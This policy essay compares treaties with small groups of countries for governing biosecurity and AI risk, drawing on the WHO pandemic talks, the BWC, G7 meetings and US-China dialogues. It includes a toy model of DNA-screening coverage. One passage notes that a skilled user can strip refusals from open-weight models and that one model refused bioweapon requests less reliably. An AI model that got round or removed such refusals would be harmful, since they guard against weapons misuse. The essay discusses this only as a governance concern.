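WHO members started negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading. They agreed on a text on 16 April 2025 after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN talks. A committee of the World Health Assembly approved it the next month by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*), and the full assembly adopted it a day later. Nearly as many countries took part as in the BWC talks, and they reached agreement in less time than the BWC working group has spent so far.

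But they did it by postponing the hardest part, a planned annex under which countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and would get a share of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Governments can't sign or ratify the agreement until members have adopted this annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Members missed their deadline of May 2026. In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement therefore won't bind anyone until well over five years after talks began.

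African governments want benefit-sharing to carry the same weight as access to samples. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) explains that they have proposed that countries or regions keep control of pathogen samples and data, and that manufacturers sign contracts before getting access. Some participants think manufacturers could obtain the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan responds that countries will share faster if they can trace who uses their data and see what they get back.

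*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush the negotiations, given what was at stake. A government that accepts poor terms in a hurry may have to live with them through the next pandemic.

A small group of vaccine-producing countries could probably write rules for sharing pathogens in a few months, but many of the samples would be in countries outside the group. The United States reached health agreements with individual countries much faster than WHO members are finishing the annex, but Ghana and Zimbabwe refused theirs over data disputes similar to the one holding up the annex. Negotiating in pairs let the willing countries go ahead without settling that disagreement.

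Opening talks to every country doesn't guarantee that all of them will join, either. In May 2025, the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly that the United States would not participate in the Pandemic Agreement (UN Geneva, 2025).

### Fast treaties and slow clubs

Governments can write international law quickly when they want to. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and other countries learned of it when monitors in Sweden picked up the radiation. Five months later, governments agreed on a convention that requires states to report such accidents, and it came into force in October. They had all just seen the same danger, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had guidelines to build on, and the convention required little more than prompt information.

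Resolution 1540 required much more. US president George W. Bush called for it in September 2003, and the Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004. It obliges every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. No parliament had to ratify it, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

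The resolution shows that a treaty-based body can act within months, but because only 15 governments took the decision, it also supports the idea that small groups are faster. Unusually, this small group could bind every other government. That would be hard to repeat now that the United States, Russia and China, which all have vetoes, agree on much less. Implementation has also been slow. Many governments missed the six-month deadline for their first report, and some still lack laws the resolution requires on biological materials.

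Informal efforts can also be slow. Preparations for the DNA-screening body IBBIS took a long time, as did the Global Partnership's search for an affordable laboratory design.

Whether a body decides by vote or by consensus may explain more of the difference in speed than whether a treaty exists. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by vote. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that three countries opposed it. Under a consensus rule, any of them could have blocked it. The next month, a UN arms conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026). Voting is quicker, but the pandemic declaration creates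 no legal duties, and a vote on autonomous weapons would not have made the United States or Russia comply.

### How speed trades off against coverage

An invented example helps show when an early start is worth more than wide coverage. Suppose governments want to stop people from buying dangerous DNA over the next ten years. A club of countries can introduce screening after one year and cover 80 per cent of attempted purchases. A treaty would take five years but cover 95 per cent.

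Each year before screening starts counts as a full unprotected year, and each year afterwards counts only by the share of attempts that screening misses. The club starts screening after one year and misses 20% of attempts, so over ten years it leaves 1 + (9 × 0.20) = 2.8 unprotected years. The treaty starts after five years and misses 5%, so it leaves 5 + (5 × 0.05) = 5.25, nearly twice as many as the club.

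This assumes that a buyer who would have used a screened supplier gives up, but some will look for another supplier. Let *c* be the covered share and *d*, for displacement, the fraction of covered attempts that move to a supplier outside the rules. The unprotected share is then (1 − *c*) + *dc*. Suppose *d* is 0.5 for the club, because unscreened suppliers are still easy to find, and 0.1 for the treaty, because few are left. The club now misses 60 per cent of attempts and the treaty 14.5 per cent.

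| Unprotected years out of ten | Club alone | Treaty alone | Club from year 1, treaty from year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 2.8 | 5.25 | 2.05 |
| With displacement | 6.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The treaty now does better than the club, but only because its displacement, *d*, is lower. If *d* were the same for both, the club would do better at every value below 1. With the treaty's *d* fixed at 0.1, the club does better whenever fewer than about 41 per cent of its covered buyers go elsewhere. The treaty also loses its lead if negotiators need more than about 5.8 years.

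The value of *d* depends on what governments are trying to control. A buyer looking for unscreened DNA has to find a company, pay it and receive a parcel, and any of these steps may deter or expose them. Somebody refused by a closed AI model can download an open one in an afternoon, so displacement could be close to 1 once an equally capable open model exists, and neither 80 nor 95 per cent coverage would then help much. Even for DNA, *d* might not be low under a treaty if the remaining 5 per cent of suppliers advertise online and ship worldwide.

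Both starting assumptions are generous. Few DNA suppliers are publicly known to screen their orders, so a club would probably struggle to reach 80 per cent in a year. The recent treaty talks make five years look optimistic for a treaty, and one that took eight would leave 8.3 unprotected years. The example also assumes that attempts in year two and year nine are equally dangerous. If AI steadily makes attempts more common or more likely to succeed, the later years should count for more, which favours the treaty.

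Starting with a club and adding a treaty in year five gives the best result, whether or not buyers move, as long as the club doesn't seriously delay the treaty. If buyers do move, skipping the club would be better only if the club delayed the treaty by more than about three and a half years. Some delay is plausible, because governments that already have a working arrangement may lose interest in a treaty, and those outside may resent the arrangement. The dispute over transfers in the BWC talks is partly about export controls of the kind that Australia Group members coordinate.

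### Do fewer members agree sooner?

The argument for small groups depends on three claims: a few governments agree sooner than many, their agreement leads to action, and they control what they are trying to regulate.

A simple calculation supports the claim that smaller groups agree more easily. If each government independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 93 per cent for a group of seven, 65 per cent for the Australia Group's 43 participants, and 16 per cent for 185 governments.

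In practice, though, governments coordinate their decisions. One ambassador often speaks for a whole region, and Iran and Russia agreed a week before the August session to work together more closely on the BWC. A negotiation among 185 governments may therefore involve only a dozen positions. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for the people or institutions whose consent a change requires. He argues that adding one never makes change easier, but makes no difference if the new player's preferences fall between those of the existing ones. Agreement can therefore be harder to reach between two governments with opposed preferences than among forty with similar ones.

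The strongest recent case for small groups is James Lewis's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026). Lewis argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons ignore what made earlier agreements possible. In his view, governments must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they must agree that they need to act on it, and there must be few of them. He thinks that each new participant makes success less likely, that the UN is the wrong place to begin, and that including company leaders as equals could turn negotiations into seminars.

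However, this is not a reason to leave the subject to the G7. Lewis says that an AI agreement without China would have limited value, and he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a place. His small group would consist largely of rivals, and he doubts that China and Russia currently want serious talks. China might also negotiate mainly to slow American progress. The G7 governments can meet more easily, but they include only one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, and they adopted nothing binding on AI at Évian.

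Lewis also thinks the danger is smaller than many people suppose, because biological weapons are easy to make but difficult to use and may infect the attacker's own side. He thinks AI does not change that. These are fair reasons to expect most governments not to use them. But he understates how often people have used them, overlooking the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War. The risk of infecting their own side also does less to deter groups that want to kill as many people as possible.

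### Does agreement lead to action?

An informal group's agreements can lead to very little, as with the GHSA's statement on AI. The Australia Group's agreements have more effect because its members write them into national law.

Treaty bodies can also produce agreement without action. Guthrie suggests judging the BWC's cooperation mechanism by whether it attracts money that donors would not have spent anyway. If governments merely send their existing projects through it, four years of negotiation will have achieved little. He noticed that delegates rarely raised this, and that many of those proposing changes had clearly never worked on a development project.

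*Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, written by three specialists for the German Marshall Fund, a Washington-based think tank, treats that kind of gap as the main problem. It calls the BWC and the International Health Regulations "indispensable", but argues that technology is changing faster than governments can draft rules. It proposes regularly involving experts in biology, biotechnology and emerging risks in diplomatic and security work, so that existing knowledge reaches decision-makers. Their work would supplement the treaties.

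This is sensible and cheap, and a government could start next month without asking anyone else. Better advice might have shortened some of the arguments in Geneva. But the dispute over transfers continues even though both sides understand the equipment, such as fermenters, well enough, because exporters want to be able to refuse a sale and importers want to stop them from doing so. More experts would help most with questions that confuse governments, such as what a new AI design tool can do, and less with those where governments want different things.

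### Do the members control what they want to regulate?

Whether small groups are faster than treaties depends on the safeguard. The United States could regulate most of the strongest closed AI models by itself, but a group of Western countries has no authority over China's open models.

A small group therefore has the clearest advantage when several countries share control of something and no important supplier is outside the group. Laboratory equipment comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, which may be one reason the Australia Group has lasted forty years.

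### Can any agreement keep up with AI?

A harsher criticism is that small groups and treaties are both too slow for the difference in their speed to matter. The Global Partnership took most of 2025 to adopt a strategy on new technologies, which is quick for 31 members, but a developer can release several new models in that time. On this view, companies and national governments make the decisions that matter. A developer can tighten its safeguards on the day it releases a model, and President Trump restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models without a treaty.

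National action can also be slow, as the delay to the American policy on DNA screening showed. Company promises are quicker but easier to change. In early October, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for companies to strengthen their controls on risks including biosecurity. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objects that this voluntary accord lets companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

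In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposes agreeing in advance on warning signs and on what each should set off. In 2023, for example, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised him to wait, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

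Panjabi is watching for three developments in AI. The first is evidence that a person without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. He wants independent testers to look for such evidence before a model is released. The second is an order for a dangerous sequence that AI has designed. Spotting one would require design tools to mark their output so that others can trace it. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. In response to that, he proposes wider screening by DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop machines and automated laboratories, but a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not moved since January.

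This plan is attractive mainly because governments would have their arguments before the emergency. It would suit a small group such as the G7, which could agree on a list of warning signs without writing a treaty. But some of the responses have to be in place before the warning can arrive, because nobody can recognise an AI-designed sequence by its mark unless developers have already built the marking into their tools. Evidence about beginners also comes slowly, and developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their trial. A trigger based on such trials would need a faster kind of test, or a rule for acting on incomplete results.

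Anthropic already has something similar in its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, which determine how strictly it protects a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Most of that ban exists already. The BWC forbids its members to make biological weapons by any method, including methods unknown in 1972, and Resolution 1540 requires every government to forbid private groups to do so. A new resolution could draw attention to AI and press governments to enforce their laws, but the basic prohibition does not need updating each time a developer releases a model.

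The same is true of some practical safeguards. A rule that names particular AI models or sets a limit on computing power may be out of date within months, but a rule that every DNA supplier must know its customers can stay in place for years while a technical body updates the software that checks orders. The customer rule could still be useful if governments took five years to agree on it, although it would offer no protection in the meantime.

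## Who is left out, and does it matter?

Governments can agree faster in a small group partly because they don't have to persuade the countries outside it. In 2025 members of the Global Partnership ran projects in 158 countries. Only 30 countries and the EU belong to it, so at least 128 of the host countries were not members. None of the members is African, although the Partnership's largest joint initiative is in Africa. China and Russia don't belong to the Partnership or to most of the other groupings.

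| Body | China | Russia | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership | Outside | Lost its place in 2014 | None |
| Australia Group | Outside | Outside | None |
| GHSA's biosafety and biosecurity group, 2023 | Outside | Outside | Several, including Nigeria and Ghana |
| Network of government AI institutes | Outside | Outside | Kenya |
| BWC | Member | Member | Most |

### Gaps in coverage

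A country's absence matters most when it controls something the rules need to cover. For AI that country is China, whose developers publish the best open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. That is a weakness in the chatbot on the company's own website, but it matters less for downloaded copies, because a skilled user can remove the refusals from any open model.

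Companies sometimes fill such a gap themselves, as Chinese DNA suppliers have done by joining the voluntary screening consortium.

Russia's absence probably matters less. Even as a member, Russia kept the Partnership away from biological work, so readmitting Russia would be unlikely to open its military laboratories. Russia is still in the BWC, the only body in the table where other governments can question it about those laboratories.

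Most host countries create no such gap, because a government doesn't have to join a group to accept its help, as Laos has shown.

### Who sets the priorities?

The problem for host countries is who makes the decisions. Chatham House found that many outsiders see the Partnership as a Western body. One practical effect is that when Russian media accuse a health minister of hosting a secret foreign laboratory, the minister can't reply that their own government helped write the programme's rules.

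Even a country that trusts the Partnership may get a project it would not have chosen. It can refuse, as Ghana and Zimbabwe refused their health agreements with the United States, and members changed their original plans after the Ebola epidemic because they needed African governments' consent. But refusing gives a country limited influence over what a donor funds, since a ministry that turns down a secure freezer doesn't get malaria tests instead.

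Africa CDC has pressed for more than a right to refuse. It promotes a "New Public Health Order", which includes stronger African institutions, more domestic funding and more respectful partnerships with outsiders.

The Partnership has responded mainly by working through Africa CDC. According to the Global Partnership, Africa CDC has reviewed the first five years of its biosafety and biosecurity programme, with the African Society for Laboratory Medicine and other partners, and chosen priorities for 2025 to 2030. African governments can now compare a donor's proposal with a list from their own continent's agency. That is a real improvement, though the Partnership's members also supported the review, and no donor has to follow the list. Members could give the list more influence by publishing each year which priorities they have funded.

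The Partnership could also admit more countries, as France suggested when it took the chair. This should be easier than widening most international bodies, because little depends on its members' joint decisions, so one more member that might object would do limited harm. But members might share less about weaknesses in particular laboratories if more governments could read what they shared.

It is less clear what a new member would gain. Kenya, for example, would hear about donors' plans earlier and could object to a declaration, but each donor would still control its own budget. Similarly, Ethiopia has chaired the GHSA's steering group, and Uganda has led its biosafety and biosecurity work with Africa CDC, but the GHSA has no fund for them to direct.

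### The guests at Évian

The G7 tried another way of including outsiders at its June 2026 summit. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, argues that the summit showed a G7 of "flexible geometry", which keeps its small membership but works with different outsiders on different subjects. France brought Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into the preparations as well as the summit. About a dozen technology executives, including the heads of AI companies from India and Japan, joined the leaders for lunch.

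This is a fair description of who is invited. The best evidence for a wider change is an alliance of G7 members, several middle powers and companies that aims to reduce dependence on single suppliers of critical minerals by 2030. Governments could build a similar alliance for DNA screening with the main supplier countries and companies.

They did nothing like that for AI. The Policy Center for the New South acknowledges that the lunch created no formal arrangements, but calls it an important precedent. None of the 11 executives it names came from a Chinese company or a DNA supplier. The invited governments contributed mostly on economic subjects such as supply chains, minerals and development finance. France invited them, and the United States, which chairs the G7 in 2027, can choose other guests or none. The institute says the approach raises "profound questions about legitimacy, representation,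 and the future direction of global governance".

The companies disagreed on who should be included. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly favoured coordination among democracies and tighter export controls on China. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a more open, global approach based on technical standards and testing. A coalition of democracies might agree sooner, but it would leave out China, the main source of open models.

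China is also recruiting countries outside the G7. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If both sides keep recruiting, a government in Africa or Southeast Asia could face two sets of AI rules that it did not help write.

### Do informal groups weaken treaties?

Critics say informal groups draw money and attention away from treaties and encourage forum shopping, in which a government takes a problem to whichever body is most likely to give it what it wants. Powerful states can do this more easily because other countries want their money or access to their markets.

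The United States, for example, refused to join the WHO Pandemic Agreement and then began signing health agreements with individual countries, which the World Health Summit criticised. African governments can hold out for vaccines in return for pathogen samples in the WHO talks, but they have less to bargain with if they have already promised their samples to the United States.

But the United States had rejected the treaty before it signed these agreements, so they cannot have caused the rejection, though they did make it easier to stay out.

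There is less evidence that informal groups deprive treaties of money. The BWC's support office has a tiny budget compared with Canada's biological security programme, but nobody has shown that Canada would otherwise have given the money to the BWC. Attention may be scarcer than money, since a small foreign ministry might have only one official to cover the BWC, the GHSA and every donor's workshop.

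Supporters of informal groups reply that these groups pay for work that treaties require, try out ideas and build support for them. Members of the Global Partnership have paid for such work in Africa, through the project that brought three more states into the BWC and helped others with their laws. Each new member can speak in BWC meetings and, because decisions require consensus, block a proposal. The donors therefore paid to give these governments a veto they don't have over the Partnership's own work.

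Informal groups have been less successful at winning over a treaty's opponents. The Partnership, for example, has supported a science review under the BWC, but arguments over the review continue in Geneva.

The effect on a treaty seems to depend on what the informal arrangement replaces. Legal help for a new BWC member leaves that country free to take any position in the talks. An agreement between two countries about access to pathogens settles for them much of what the WHO negotiators are trying to decide.

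### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After their first meeting, in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" to keep non-state groups from obtaining powerful AI models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the resulting dialogue as significant and undervalued.

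At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither quoted passage mentions biological weapons. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

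Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could have included tests for biological risk. The agreement he reported afterwards was that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

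The incident channel could still help with biological threats. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that an open model released the week before can guide a beginner through making a virus. A prompt warning would give American health agencies and DNA suppliers some time to prepare, even though nobody could recall the model. But it isn't clear that such a discovery would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

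Excluding China could also be dangerous. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton applies the idea of a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another, which arms itself in response. American politicians and company leaders say AI might be able to end humanity, while calling for China to be kept behind. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States would use a lead in AI to develop biological weapons, whatever it intends.

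Paxton offers this as a possibility and cites no evidence that AI has changed how Chinese officials see American intentions. But the suspicion would not be new, since China was already making accusations about American-supported laboratories in the former Soviet Union. Such suspicion is a good reason to keep talking about biology even if neither side will accept limits on its AI.

### What experts from both countries have agreed

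Unofficial meetings have produced more detail on biology than the summits. In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which makes seven requests to governments and others. It calls for mandatory checks on both DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws, which is more than either the US or Chinese government requires. The two groups also agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

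CACDA's name gives the statement some weight in Beijing, but a statement by two nongovernmental organisations doesn't commit either government. It focuses on misuse by non-state groups, the easiest topic for both countries to accept, so neither organisation had to discuss what the other country's armed forces might be doing.

INHR/CNAS went into more detail in December 2025, with 20 recommendations from its track II dialogue. The 14 organisations that endorsed them include four with Chinese ties, St Petersburg State University in Russia, a military research institution in India and a development group based in Guinea and Switzerland.

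Several of the recommendations are specific enough to use. Governments should test powerful models for dangerous biological abilities, but without making anything dangerous in a laboratory to check whether a model's advice works. They should require makers of synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines to carry out screening, and consider whether to limit open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Chinese organisations endorsed that last point, which is encouraging because Chinese companies rely so much on open release, although they agreed only that governments should consider a limit.

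The experts also recommended that every government name one institution as its official technical contact on AI and biology, which would help with the unstaffed incident channel. This would cost very little, and an American official who received a warning about a model would know whom to call in Beijing. The experts suggested it nine months before Trump and Xi agreed to create their channel.

### The Tianjin guidelines

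The dialogue's experts also pointed to an earlier agreement, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, as a model. Ideas can move between treaties and informal groups, as these guidelines did. China and Pakistan proposed a model code for biologists to BWC members in 2016. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, then developed the guidelines outside the treaty and published them in 2021.

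The ten principles cover a scientist's work from planning to publication. Under them, scientists should obey the law, look for possible harm at each stage of a project and, before publishing a result, think about how somebody might misuse it. Institutions should train their staff and give them a way to raise concerns. The guidelines are voluntary, and universities or governments can adapt them for their own codes.

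A code of conduct is more useful to a careless researcher, or to one who has doubts about a colleague's project and doesn't know whether to speak up, than against someone determined to make a weapon, whom it will not stop. The guidelines predate today's AI models, but a scientist who trains a design tool on virus data could ask much the same questions before publishing its weights.

The text of the guidelines has been harder to bring back into the BWC talks. The United States objected to mentioning them there, although an American university had helped write them. The two countries' governments could still argue over whether to mention the guidelines even though their scientists had agreed on the content.

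### Would two countries be enough?

For AI models, the smallest useful group may be the United States and China, because an understanding between the two governments could cover nearly all of the most capable systems, both closed and open. No other pair of governments could do that, and neither could the G7, which excludes China.

Biological misuse is one of the easier subjects for the United States and China to discuss. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes an expert panel that rated possible topics for feasibility and value. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state groups all ranked near the top. A Chinese scholar cited in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" but supports narrow work on shared risks, such as scenario exercises and exchanges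 on testing.

Specialists disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably limit China's AI development somewhat and place modest limits on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for red lines on biosecurity and other subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far for now. They want technical staff to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side making its actions depend on the other's. They say a 2024 meeting in Geneva failed partly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials, which led the discussion into trade.

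Their modest version is the most likely to survive the next dispute over computer chips. A serious weakness is their advice that the United States not press China to restrict open models. They are probably right that China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the American government encourages open models too. But the release of a dangerous open model is the case where China's cooperation would matter most. The two governments could start smaller by agreeing to have their own developers test models for biological risk before publishing the weights. Each government would decide what to do about a bad result, and China has its own reasons to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

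Two countries would not be enough for the other safeguards. A buyer refused by American and Chinese DNA suppliers could try one in Europe, and neither government can inspect a laboratory in Nigeria or report an outbreak in Laos. An agreement between the two largest AI powers would also leave out more countries than the G7 does. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks could later grow into a wider network of specialist officials. Kenya already belongs to the existing network of government AI institutes, so a joint meeting with that network would be one way to begin widening the talks.
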